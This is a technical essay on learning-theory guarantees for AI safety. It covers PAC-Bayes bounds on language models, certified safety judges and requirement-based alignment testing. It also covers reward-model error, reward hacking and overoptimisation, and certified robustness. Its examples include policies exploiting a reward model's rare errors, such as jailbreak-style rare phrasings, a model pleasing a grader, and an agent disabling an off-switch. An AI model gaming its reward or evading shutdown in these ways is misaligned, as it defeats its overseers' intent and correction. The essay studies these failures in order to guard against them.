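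The penalty depends only on the logarithm of K, but for a neural network even that is enormous. A billion parameters of 16 bits each have 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings. With 10,000 examples the penalty is about 745, and since an error rate can't exceed 1, the bound is vacuous. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) points out that other classic measures of complexity also grow with the number of parameters and often give trivial bounds for modern language models.

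PAC-Bayes bounds avoid this by dividing δ unequally among the candidates. The version that researchers now use for language models takes four steps:

1. Before seeing the data, give every possible model h a prior weight P(h), so that the weights add up to at most 1.
2. Apply Hoeffding's inequality to each model separately, allowing it a failure probability of δP(h). With m training examples, its penalty is √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m ).
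3. Add up the failure probabilities. The chance that any model at all breaks its own limit is at most δ.
4. With probability at least 1 − δ, then, every limit holds, including the limit for whichever model training selects. It doesn't matter that the same examples guided the selection.

The weights can be anything that adds up to at most 1, but a poor choice gives a useless bound. The usual choice favours models with short descriptions. Each model is written as a string of bits, with no string forming the beginning of another, and a model with an L-bit string gets the weight 2⁻ᴸ. Kraft's inequality guarantees that these weights add up to at most 1. An ordinary compressed file of C bits has no end marker, and adding one takes a few more bits, so ln(1/P(h)) is at most C ln 2 + 2 ln C. The penalty therefore grows roughly with the square root of the ratio of file size to number of examples.

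The general PAC-Bayes bound applies to a model drawn at random from a distribution, and its penalty depends on the relative entropy between that distribution and the prior. When the distribution puts all its weight on one model h, the relative entropy is ln(1/P(h)), which gives the formula above.

The bound does not depend on how the model was found. The same file with the same training score gets the same bound whether it came from gradient descent, a lucky guess or a saboteur's deliberate choice. This is very convenient for engineers, but it means that the bound carries no information about the pressures that shaped the model, which is where most arguments about learned objectives start.

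### A worked example

Zhu and colleagues apply the method to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer, for instance by running the model's code against tests. Language models complicate this because they choose each token (a word or part of a word) at random, so the reward for a prompt varies between attempts, with probabilities that depend on the model.

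Their solution is to rewrite the random choice of token by adding noise to the model's score for every possible token and taking the token with the highest total. If the noise follows the Gumbel distribution, each token has exactly the same probability as before. For a given model, the prompt and the noise now determine the output. Neither depends on the model, so Hoeffding's inequality can be applied to both.

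Their Theorem 1 covers m prompts, with n outputs sampled for each and rewards that lie in a range of width Δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every possible model,

expected reward ≥ measured reward − Δ (1 + 1/√n) √( (C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m ).

The last term has 2/δ instead of 1/δ because half of the allowed failure probability δ covers the random sampling of prompts and the other half covers that of outputs.

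Suppose a model is trained on 10,000 prompts with rewards of 0 or 1, and the update compresses to C = 80 bits. At 95 per cent confidence (δ = 0.05), C ln 2 is 55.5, 2 ln C is 8.8 and ln(2/δ) is 3.7, which add up to 67.9. Dividing by 20,000, twice the number of prompts, and taking the square root gives 0.058. The bound multiplies this by a factor that is 2 with one output per prompt, 1.125 with 64, and close to 1 with very many. So a model that averages 70 per cent on its training prompts, over very many outputs each, will average at least 64 per cent on new prompts from the same source, with 95 per cent confidence.

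With an update of ten million bits, the penalty is 18.6 and the bound is vacuous. Bringing it back to about 0.058 would take a billion prompts. The penalties for other combinations, again with many outputs per prompt, are:

| Size of the update | 10,000 prompts | 500,000 prompts | 1 billion prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 bits | 0.058 | 0.008 | 0.0002 |
| 8,000 bits | 0.53 | 0.075 | 0.002 |
| 10 million bits | 18.6 | 2.6 | 0.059 |

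If the developers had instead held out 10,000 prompts for testing, the terms in C would drop out and the penalty would be 0.014. When data is plentiful, compression bounds therefore give a weaker guarantee than a held-out test. However, they allow developers to certify a model trained on all of their data, and they help explain why a model that could have memorised its training data did not.

### From GPT-2 to safety judges

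Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, obtained the first bounds of this kind that guarantee a language model does better than random guessing. They trained versions of GPT-2, a small language model, from scratch, and restricted the training so that a short list of numbers determined everything the model learned. They then needed to describe only that list. They treated whole documents as the independent examples because the words within a document depend on one another.

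For the version with 124 million parameters, the bound on next-token error was 96.41 per cent, compared with 99.99 per cent for random guessing. The bound on how often the right token fell outside the model's top 100 guesses was 58.34 per cent. These guarantees are weak, and so was the model. It needed 10.53 bits to encode each token of held-out text, compared with 4.35 for a normally trained GPT-2, and the text it generated was often ungrammatical. The normally trained model wrote reasonable sentences, but its bound was vacuous. Lotfi and colleagues' bound does account for everything the model learned, leaving out only the random starting point and a random projection, both of which they fixed before seeing any data.

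Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, then extended these bounds to LLaMA2-70B, a model in practical use that writes good text. They counted tokens instead of documents and replaced Hoeffding's inequality with Azuma's, which allows each token to depend on those before it. At two bits per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters takes about 140 billion bits, but their dataset had 1.2 trillion tokens, so the square root in the penalty is only about 0.2 before scaling by the range of the loss. The compressed size covers all of the weights, so they did not need a frozen base model.

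The claim is narrower, however, because the bound limits the average loss only on next tokens redrawn after contexts that already occur in the training data. Lotfi and colleagues also found that the chat versions of LLaMA had looser bounds than the originals, because tuning them for dialogue had made them worse at predicting ordinary text. Developers tune models for dialogue because they want something other than good text prediction, so a model with a tighter bound on this loss is not necessarily closer to the intended objective.

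The 2026 results concern losses that matter more directly to developers. Zhu and colleagues started from Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, and certified its accuracy in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and writing database queries after further training. They first trained a teacher model with ordinary reinforcement learning, then trained a student model to imitate it. They allowed the student to differ from the base model in only 3,984 numbers and rounded each of these to one of five values. The resulting updates took between 3,426 and 7,987 bits. The students kept 84 to 97 per cent of their teachers' accuracy.

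In each of the four domains, the guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the base model's measured accuracy and 6 to 11 points below the student's. For mathematics, with 456,285 questions and an update of 7,726 bits, the penalty is about 8.6 points. Another 2.2 points come from measuring the student's score on a random sample of 4,096 of those questions.

This is progress, but simply testing the student on unused questions would have given a tighter bound. Each stage of training used 200 batches of 64 prompts, so the great majority of the mathematics questions never influenced the student. Testing it on 4,096 of those questions, with 64 outputs each, would have reduced the penalty from 11 points to about 2.4.

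Zhu and colleagues trained the database model on a reward with three levels, including a penalty for malformed answers, and then certified its plain accuracy. They could do this because the theorem applies to any bounded reward, whether or not it was used in training. A developer could also train a model to please a grader and then certify how often it tells the truth. The certificate would be valid for the truth of the model's answers on the distribution it covers, but it would not show whether the model was trying to tell the truth or to please the grader.

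*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) certifies safety judges, which are language models that label other models' outputs as safe or unsafe. The paper adapts five existing judges to four sets of labelled examples. Its smallest update to an 8-billion-parameter judge has one two-bit number for each of 32 layers and a single 16-bit scale for all of them, which makes 80 bits in total. The update in the worked example is therefore realistic.

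On BeaverTails, which has 300,567 training examples, these compact updates gave certified error rates of 16.9 to 22.6 per cent, close to the judges' test error rates of 16.2 to 21.3 per cent. A standard fine-tuning method had test errors 2.1 to 6.7 points lower, but its updates took 0.8 million to 28 million bits and all its bounds were vacuous. On Egida, a collection of only 792 attempts to trick models into unsafe answers, the certified error rates were 36.0 to 39.5 per cent. Lamb and colleagues also compared their bounds with held-out tests. On the two smallest sets, holding out about a tenth of the data was enough for the held-out test to give the tighter bound.

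An error rate of 17 per cent combines missed harms and false alarms. If one kind of harm makes up 1 per cent of the examples, a judge can miss every instance of it and add only one percentage point to its error rate. The certificate also applies only to a fixed source of outputs. The responses in BeaverTails came from a small model, Alpaca-7B, so the certificate covers judging Alpaca-7B on those kinds of prompts. A different model, a new system prompt or a new mix of requests requires a new calculation on new labelled examples. An agent trained to produce outputs the judge approves is also a different source, so the certificate does not cover judging its outputs.

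### What the frozen model hides

Zhu et al. and Lamb et al. count only the bits needed to describe the update. The base model, with its billions of trained parameters, adds no bits, and neither do the recipe for applying the update or the fixed random matrices it uses. This is legitimate because a prior may depend on anything settled before the data arrived. The bound still covers the performance of the base model and update together.

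But the small penalty doesn't show that the whole model or its goals are simple. Pretraining could have given the base model several dispositions, and a tiny update might select one of them. In principle, a single bit could switch a model between two goals while barely changing the penalty. Description length measures how many bits it takes to specify the update, which may have little to do with how much the model's behaviour changes.

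Leaving the base model out of the complexity term also requires that its developers did not train it on the examples used to compute the bound, which is difficult to check. Lamb and colleagues write that they know of no such overlap for their judges. Zhu and colleagues use well-known public datasets, some years older than the base model. If its pretraining included those questions and answers, the prior depends on the sample and the theorem does not apply.

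A preference for short descriptions can even favour the wrong goal. In the original CoinRun levels, an agent that runs right and an agent that seeks coins would collect about the same reward. "Run right" probably takes fewer bits to describe, in which case the bound on its average loss is tighter.

A bound for cases from a different source requires a new sample from that source. Zhu and colleagues tested each of their four specialists on the other three domains, using new labelled examples. Nine of the 12 resulting bounds exceeded the base model's accuracy, but there was no way to predict which nine from the theorem for the original domain.

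### A distribution over requirements

PAC learning takes the loss and the distribution as given. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) regard the alignment problem as the gap between that loss and what people want. They try to treat this gap as a question about generalisation too, in a framework called Aligned-PAC learning.

A self-driving car that learns by imitating human drivers illustrates the gap between low average loss and safe driving. Model A predicts human steering on wide, empty roads slightly better than model B, but is much worse at avoiding rare hazards. Because wide, empty roads are so common, A has the lower average loss, though any passenger would prefer B. No amount of extra data would change this ranking, because A is better as measured by the loss.

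The paper's remedy is to replace the single loss with many requirements, each consisting of a loss, a distribution of examples, and a threshold for acceptable loss. One requirement might test a car's ordinary steering, and another might test for collisions on examples that all involve hazards. Once the car meets the steering threshold, further improvement in steering doesn't count, so it can't make up for failing the hazard test. The requirements come from a distribution T, and the aim is to minimise the chance that the model fails a requirement drawn at random from T.

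Developers can check a finished model by drawing fresh requirements from T and fresh examples for each, and accepting the model only if its average loss is within the threshold on every requirement. Suppose they want to be 95 per cent sure that the model fails by more than 0.05 on at most 1 per cent of requirements, weighted by T. By Theorem 4 in the paper, 600 requirements with 139 examples each, or 83,400 examples in total, are enough.

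By Hoeffding's inequality, 139 examples are enough to expose a failure of more than 0.05 at least half the time. If more than 1 per cent of requirements had such failures, each draw would expose one with a probability of at least 0.005. The chance that 600 draws would expose none is then at most e⁻³, just under 5 per cent.

Measuring exactly how far performance on the training requirements overstates performance on T is much harder. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua score each failure by the square of the excess loss and define the misalignment gap as the average score over T minus the average over the training requirements. Their simplest method needs about 350,000 new requirements and 70 million examples to estimate the gap to within 0.01. A more complex method needs fewer examples, but they prove that in the worst case the number of requirements must grow with the inverse square of the allowed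 error.

These guarantees cover a model that was final before the test began. If the developers use the results to improve it, they need new requirements for the next test. Researchers do not yet know how many requirements a model must train on before we can expect it to satisfy unseen ones.

The paper gives an algorithm for satisfying the training requirements. It trains a series of models, each time putting more weight on the requirements that earlier models failed, and then picks one of the models at random each time it has to act. The proof assumes that some model satisfies every requirement by a margin, and that each round of training succeeds on its weighted task. With 600 requirements and a margin of 0.1, the theorem shows that about 30,000 rounds are enough, and each round trains a model. The guarantee applies to the average over the random pick, so individual models may fail some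 requirements.

The larger difficulty is where T comes from. If every requirement for CoinRun places the coin at the right-hand end, the agent that runs right will pass 600 of them and earn the certificate. If 5 per cent of the requirements move the coin and the agent clearly fails those, its chance of passing is less than one in a million. So the method catches a wrong goal efficiently if somebody has thought of the kind of situation that reveals it. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge that all their guarantees are relative to T. T may contain many near-duplicate requirements and still omit an important one, and its weights determine how much each requirement counts. They suggest that an AI agent could propose the requirements, but warn that it might share blind spots with the model under test.

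This is still an improvement on a single average. It accounts for rare situations by giving them their own distributions, and it lets people state what they want piece by piece. But it replaces one assumption about the loss with another about T, and it allows failure on a small share of the requirements, which might include the most important one.

### Objectives that no finite sample settles

All of these bounds apply to cases that finish and can then be scored, but some safety requirements have no natural end. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2022) studies requirements written in linear temporal logic, a formal language with words such as "always" and "eventually". It proves that an agent in an environment with unknown probabilities can learn to satisfy such a requirement, in the PAC sense, only if the requirement is always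 decided within some fixed number of steps. PAC learning here allows the number of samples to depend on the size of the environment and on the accuracy and confidence required, but not on the unknown probabilities.

A single violation refutes the requirement "never disables the off-switch", but no finite stretch of good behaviour confirms it. Suppose an agent must choose between two maintenance routines. One never touches the switch, and the other has a one-in-a-billion chance of disabling it each time it runs. If the agent goes on forever, the first routine satisfies the requirement and the second almost certainly violates it. Yet after ten million trials of each, there is a 99 per cent chance that neither has disabled the switch. More trials would help with this routine, but however many are run, another routine could have a chance of disabling the switch so small that the trials would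 probably miss it.

Adding a deadline changes the answer. If the requirement is "does not disable the off-switch in the first 1,000 steps", the second routine fails only once in a million runs, so an agent that can't tell the routines apart loses almost nothing by choosing the wrong one. A discount factor, like the one in Nayebi's Theorem 3, has the same effect, because events far enough in the future count for less than the error the developers tolerate.

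No real system runs forever, and for a short task, a guarantee that holds until a deadline seems to be enough. Long deployments are much harder to test. An agent that makes one decision per second for ten years makes about 315 million of them. If each test case is a whole ten-year run, showing with 95 per cent confidence that the agent has less than a 1 per cent chance of disabling the switch takes 299 runs without a failure, or nearly 3,000 years of operation. Testers can run copies in parallel, but only if they can recreate the conditions of the tenth year in advance.

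### Which assumptions average bounds support

These bounds provide no evidence that a model has an objective. They use only the model's scores and sometimes its size, so they hold for a table of memorised answers as well as for an agent with plans.

If developers have an explicit learned utility function, such as a reward model, a generalisation bound can limit its average error on a given distribution. This is weaker than, and slightly different from, the assumption that the learned objective is close to the intended one on every history. In the earlier example for Nayebi's Theorem 2, the mean squared error had to be below about seven parts in a hundred billion. Getting Hoeffding's penalty that low would take about 3 × 10²⁰ labelled histories. A sharper formula is available if the test record is perfect, but it would still require about 40 billion. If developers test a policy instead of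 a utility function, the bound concerns only the policy's behaviour, which several objectives may explain equally well.

The developers measure behaviour directly, so they don't need to assume that it follows from the objective. The bounds don't support persistence, because they cover one fixed model and one fixed source of cases, and the certificate no longer holds if either changes. They also assume that the intended objective, given as a reward, a set of labels or the distribution T, is correct. On Egida, for example, an answer counts as unsafe if most of five human annotators said it was, so a judge that learned the annotators' shared mistakes would have a better certificate than one that corrected them.

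Average bounds fit the safety case of Buhl and colleagues much better. If the tolerable rate is 1 per cent and the system's measured rate is 0.5 per cent, then by Hoeffding's inequality a held-out test needs about 60,000 independent cases. That is practical for tasks that a program can grade. Open-ended research would require 60,000 reliable human verdicts, and Buhl and colleagues propose to supervise such work by debate because people find it hard to judge unaided.

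## Why an accurate reward model does not guarantee a good policy

A trained network rarely contains a goal that anyone can read and compare with the intended one. The reward model used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots, comes closest to an exception. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train the reward model to predict which answer people will prefer. The developers then train the policy to get high scores from that model. Because the reward model returns a number for any prompt and answer, its average error is easy to test and certify.

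The policy may still learn some other goal, as the CoinRun agent did. Even if it maximises the reward model's score perfectly, its behaviour can be terrible despite the reward model having a tiny average error.

### One bad action in 10,000

Suppose a policy chooses one of 10,000 actions, all equally common in the training data. For 9,999 of them, the true reward is 0.5 and the reward model scores them correctly. The last has a true reward of 0, but the model scores it 1. The model's average error is only 0.0001, yet the policy that maximizes its score picks the bad action every time and gets a true reward of 0, while choosing at random gets almost 0.5 on average.

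The reward model's average error was low because the bad action was rare in the data used to measure it. Optimisation made the action common because the reward model scored it too highly, so the policy itself caused the distribution shift.

A much larger error can be harmless if it is the same for every action, a case described in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026). A reward model that scores every action 0.3 too high has an average error 3,000 times larger than in the example, but it still ranks the actions perfectly, so the policy loses no reward.

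### Error-regret mismatch

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang et al., 2025) uses the term error-regret mismatch for when a reward model has low error on its training distribution but produces a policy with high regret. The paper divides errors by the gap between the highest and lowest true rewards, and scales regret so that the worst policy has a regret of 1. For a given error ε and regret L, a data distribution is safe if every reward model with an average error of at most ε leads to a policy with regret below L, and unsafe otherwise.

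Their positive theorem requires the data to give every action in every situation some probability, however small. For any L above zero, some ε is then small enough to make the distribution safe. When there is only one decision to make, it is enough that

ε < dL/√2,

where d is the probability of the rarest action. With more decisions, the formula has an extra factor that depends on the discount rate and the range of possible returns. The bound is tight to within a factor of √2.

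In the example, d is 0.0001, so ruling out the worst policy requires an error below about 0.00007. The reward model's error on this scale is 0.0002, because the true rewards span only 0.5. The gap is small here, but language models have far more than 10,000 actions. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token answers. The rarest therefore has a probability of at most one in 10⁴⁷, and no test could establish an average error that low.

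The negative theorem starts with a fixed error bound, ε. Under the theorem, a data distribution is unsafe if some policy has regret of at least L and its actions have a total probability below ε in the data. The proof uses a reward model that gives that policy's actions very high scores and is correct everywhere else. Because those actions are rare in the data, the high scores barely change the average error, but they make the bad policy optimal.

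A chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb could comply in any language, or with an emoji in place of every space. Some of these styles will be very rare in the training data, and the reward model can overrate one of them while barely increasing its average error. Collecting different data does not necessarily help. If the allowed error is ε and there are at least 1/ε bad policies with no actions in common, every data distribution is unsafe, because these policies cannot all be common in the data at once. For an allowed error of 1 per cent, 100 separate harmful styles are enough.

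These are worst-case results, and they don't show how often training produces such a reward model. In a summary of the paper, Lukas Fluri notes that deep learning often does better than the worst case, and he leaves open how far the theorems explain the failures seen in practice. But showing that a reward model has low average error is not enough alone to rule out the worst case, because the bad reward models also have low average error.

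### What a KL penalty changes

In RLHF, developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward model's score that grows as the policy moves away from a reference policy, typically the model as it was before RLHF. The penalty is the KL divergence between the two policies times a strength λ. The best policy then gives each action a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(score/λ).

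If the reference policy chooses uniformly among the 10,000 actions, the odds of the bad action are exp(0.5/λ) to 9,999. When λ is 0.05, the exponential is about 22,000, and the policy picks the bad action about 69 per cent of the time. When λ is 0.2, the exponential is about 12, and the policy picks the bad action about 0.1 per cent of the time.

The stronger penalty works here because the bad action's score is only 0.5 above the rest. If the reward model gave it 2.4 instead of 1, the policy would pick it 57 per cent of the time even with λ at 0.2, and the average error would be only 0.00024. If the bad action had a probability of one in a million, a score of 3.3 would have about the same effect, with an average error of about three in a million. As an action gets rarer, the score needed to overcome the penalty grows only logarithmically, while the action's weight in the average shrinks in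 proportion to its probability. So the rarer a bad action is, the harder it is to tell from the average error that the reward model overrates it enough to overcome the penalty.

Fluri and colleagues prove general versions of both points. If the data covers everything and the reference policy is not already the best policy under the true reward minus the penalty, a low enough error guarantees that training produces a policy with less regret than the reference. They also prove that, for any fixed penalty strength and allowed error, a data distribution is unsafe if the actions of some worst possible policy are rare enough in it.

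They also prove a negative result for RLHF, where the error concerns predicted preferences instead of scores. It applies if the reference policy gives every answer some probability and, for every prompt, makes at least one bad answer rare enough. They expect language models to meet these conditions, because most of the enormous number of possible answers are extremely unlikely. Using preferences also limits how much a wrong score adds to the measured error, because even an absurd score can change the predicted probability that people prefer that answer by at most 1.

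The effect of a reward model's errors on the policy depends on how quickly those errors become rarer as they get larger. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) argue in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the errors are light-tailed, so that large ones are exceptionally rare, loosening the penalty for diverging from the original model lets the best policies reach arbitrarily high true utility. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies get arbitrarily high scores while being no more useful than the original model. The reward models they measured were consistent with light tails, but they warn that future sources of reward might not be.

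### Proxies that cannot be hacked

One could ask for a reward model that is safe to optimise to any degree. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy reward unhackable if switching to a policy with a higher expected proxy reward never lowers the expected true reward.

Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values all three equally. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot can't partly clean a room, because the kitchen is worth no more than either room the proxy counts.

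This stops working once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and also cleans the attic 90 per cent of the time. Their proxy rewards are 1 and 0.9, but their true rewards are 1 and 1.9. Skalse and colleagues prove that in any environment with finitely many states and actions, if all randomised policies are available, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. This holds even if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy. But for any finite set of policies that differ in what they do, there are unhackable proxies that are neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward.

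A learned reward model is almost certainly hackable, but the resulting loss can be small. If a reward model is within 0.01 of the truth everywhere, it will probably misrank some pair of policies, but a policy that maximises its score loses at most 0.02 in true reward compared with the best policy. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of hackability counts every misranked pair, including pairs that training would never encounter. A small uniform error is a more useful target than unhackability, though it is as hard to certify here as it was for Nayebi's theorems.

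### How far optimisation can go

In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured what happens when a policy optimises a reward model increasingly hard. A larger "gold" reward model stood in for human judgement, and they trained smaller proxy models on its preferences. They found reward overoptimisation: as the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold reward first rose with the square root of the KL divergence and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising.

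The simplest way to optimise a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest score. In the 10,000-action example, it returns the bad action 1 per cent of the time when N is 100, 63 per cent when N is 10,000, and almost always when N is 100,000. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound on the regret of best-of-N with two parts. One shrinks as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The other grows with the square root of N, because a larger sample is also more likely to contain an answer the reward model badly overrates. The best N is therefore neither very small nor very large, and developers may have no way to find it, especially for an individual prompt.

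More preference data should push the peak further out. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out by how much. In their model, possible answers have independent, normally distributed rewards with standard deviation σ, and each prompt makes a fraction p of them relevant. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, no method can improve the expected true reward by more than

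σ √( 2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)} ).

The K term limits what a policy can gain by moving a given distance from the reference, even with perfect information. The other term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and provide no information about the rest. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise this ceiling, and more data raises it very slowly. If p is 1, going from 300,000 comparisons to 300 million raises it by only 23 per cent.

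The experiments fit this pattern well. Aouad and colleagues trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model, then found the highest gold reward that best-of-N could reach with each. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in that peak, compared with 80.3 per cent for the square root of M. Plain log M explained 99.0 per cent, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. The theory explains only the ceiling on true reward, not why reward falls with further optimisation. In the proof, the proxy is the best possible estimate given the data, so optimising it never lowers the expected true reward. In practice, true reward falls because reward models are worse than that estimate.

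Marklund and colleagues, who described the energy-grid agent, prove a more pessimistic result for highly capable agents. It is a lower bound on how much information about people's preferences a reward function must contain to be safe to optimise. The bound is a number of bits, which grows as safe outcomes become harder to pick out, divided by the chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. If the number is 2.3 bits and the chance is one in a billion, the reward function needs at least 2.3 billion bits. Each comparison supplies at most one bit, so this would take at least 2.3 billion comparisons.

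The theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, or only about outcomes in the same group. Real reward models generalise much more, so the number is a poor guide to how much data they need. The same paper shows that limited optimisation can still help. For any positive number of bits of information, optimising some reward function to some degree produces a better policy than the best one chosen without information, provided that some of the policies that looked equally good beforehand are actually better than others.

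### Making an average certificate carry over

An average certificate is still useful if the policy stays close to where developers measured the error. Let C be the average, over the policy's own outputs, of how many times likelier each one is under the policy than under the reference. Huang, Block and colleagues use a standard inequality to show that

average error on the policy's outputs ≤ √( C × mean squared error on the reference's outputs ).

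In the example, the mean squared error is 0.0001. For a policy that always picks the bad action, C is 10,000, so the bound is 1, which is exactly the error on that action. If C were 4, the bound would be 0.02. The inequality holds whatever goal the policy has, because it depends only on how often the policy produces each output.

However, C grows quickly. For best-of-N it is about N/2, so with 8,192 answers to choose from, keeping the average error within 0.05 requires a mean squared error below about 6 × 10⁻⁷. If every token in a 1,000-token answer is 1 per cent more likely under the policy than under the reference, the whole answer is about 21,000 times more likely.

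Penalising C directly, known as a χ² penalty, is safer than penalising the KL divergence. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue for it in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* on the grounds that the KL penalty is too weak. An action's probability can grow exponentially with its score under a KL penalty, but only linearly under a χ² penalty. In the example, subtracting 0.05 × (C − 1)/2 from the score makes the policy pick the bad action 0.11 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for a KL penalty with λ at 0.05. The two penalty strengths are not strictly comparable, but the difference in growth is general.

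However, no penalty can work well both when a high score is wrong and when it is right. Suppose the action with a score of 1 could be either bad or really worth 1. A policy that picks this action with probability q loses 0.5q if the action is bad and 0.5(1 − q) if it is good, so it loses at least 0.25 in one of the two cases. Huang, Block and colleagues prove a lower bound of this kind for every algorithm that has access only to the scores and the reference policy.

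In longer interactions, small changes to each action can add up to a very different situation. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) therefore penalise changes in how often the policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. They also replace average error with the correlation r between proxy and true reward under the reference policy. The reward model that scores everything 0.3 too high is perfect by this measure (r = 1), while the one in the 10,000-action example has r = −1.

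For positive r, there is a proven lower bound on the improvement in true reward. If r is 0.9 and the policy raises the proxy by one standard deviation, the true reward rises by at least 0.14 standard deviations when the χ² divergence is 4. When the divergence is 9, the bound is negative, so it does not guarantee any improvement.

One test of the penalty used a simulator in which a policy gives insulin to diabetic patients and the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. The reference policy had a true reward of −72,600. Optimising the proxy without a penalty lowered this to −599,000, and the usual KL penalty on actions gave −73,400, slightly worse than the reference. The χ² penalty on situations and actions gave −47,600, close to the −43,400 from training on the true reward. For each penalty, the figure comes from the strength that did best on the true reward, which developers would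 not normally know.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) goes further by training the policy against the worst true reward consistent with a given correlation. Both guarantees apply only to policies that do only things the reference policy sometimes does. For any other behavior, the correlation places no limit on how bad the true reward could be.

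Another approach is to make the reward model itself pessimistic. Suppose it never scores an action above its true value, and the policy picks the action with the highest score. That action's true value is at least its score, which is at least the score of the best action. So the policy's regret is at most the amount by which the reward model underrates the best action. As *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains, the data then needs to cover one good policy well instead of every policy. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports experiments in which policies trained on a pessimistic reward model did better without a KL penalty than with one.

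It is difficult to make scores low enough that they reliably avoid overestimating the reward, but not so low that they are useless for choosing between answers. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) describes a case where each of two answers has a value of 0 under at least one reward function that fits the data. A pessimistic method, which gives each answer the lowest value consistent with the data, has to score both at 0 and has no basis for choosing the good one.

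Developers can also collect new labels on whatever the policy has started to do. In the 10,000-action example, one correct label on the bad action would fix the reward model. If 50 actions had the same flaw and a label on one revealed nothing about the others, fixing them all could take 50 rounds. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeatedly retraining reward models on new human feedback slows overoptimisation, but the gains shrink with each round. Each correction comes only after the policy has found the flaw, so this approach, like the debate safety case, depends on a low-stakes setting.

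## Certified robustness around known inputs

A low average error puts almost no limit on the error in a single rare case. Certified robustness does limit that error, but only within a region around a particular input. A robustness certificate guarantees that a trained model's output has a stated property for every input, however rare, within some distance of an input x, such as a photograph. Usually the property is that the output is the same as at x.

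Most of these certificates come from bound propagation or randomized smoothing. Bound propagation uses the model's weights to produce a proof. Randomized smoothing only requires running the model, but its guarantee has a small probability of being wrong.

### Bound propagation

Consider a tiny network whose input x lies between −1 and 1. It has two hidden units, which compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and its output is their sum. The simplest way to try to prove that the output stays below 1.5 is to work out an interval for each unit in turn. Both hidden units lie between 0 and 1, so this method bounds the output between 0 and 2, which is too loose to prove the property. The output is the absolute value of x, so it never exceeds 1. The method overestimates it because the hidden units' intervals are computed separately, even though both units depend on the same x and can't both be 1 at once.

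Linear bounds keep track of this dependence. For x between −1 and 1, max(0, x) is at most (1 + x)/2 and max(0, −x) is at most (1 − x)/2. When we add these bounds, x cancels and the output is at most 1.

In larger networks, even linear bounds are somewhat loose, so verification tools also split the problem into cases. In the example, plain intervals are good enough if we consider positive and negative x separately. When x is between 0 and 1, the second hidden unit is always 0 and the output is at most 1. The same argument works for negative x. This technique, branch and bound, keeps splitting the pieces where the bounds are too loose until it has proved the property for every piece, found a counterexample or run out of time. In the worst case, the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of units.

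According to the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), bounds of this kind can be loose enough to cause "stupid mistakes", but they work well in practice. The mistakes are failures to prove true statements, and a correctly implemented tool never proves a false one.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing certifies a modified version of the model. The modified version adds random noise to the input many times, runs the original model on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved how stable this vote is. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the winning answer has a probability of at least p₁ on each noisy copy, and every other answer has a probability of at most p₂. Then the vote has the same winner for every input within a distance

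R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.01, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 2.33 and −2.33, so R is about 1.16.

Moving the input by a distance d moves the cloud of noisy copies by d/σ standard deviations. The old and new clouds overlap, which limits how much the probability of any answer can change. In the worst case, the probability of the winning answer falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − d/σ). In the example, this lower bound is 91 per cent at a distance of 0.5, 63 per cent at a distance of 1, and 50 per cent at 1.16, where another answer could be equally likely.

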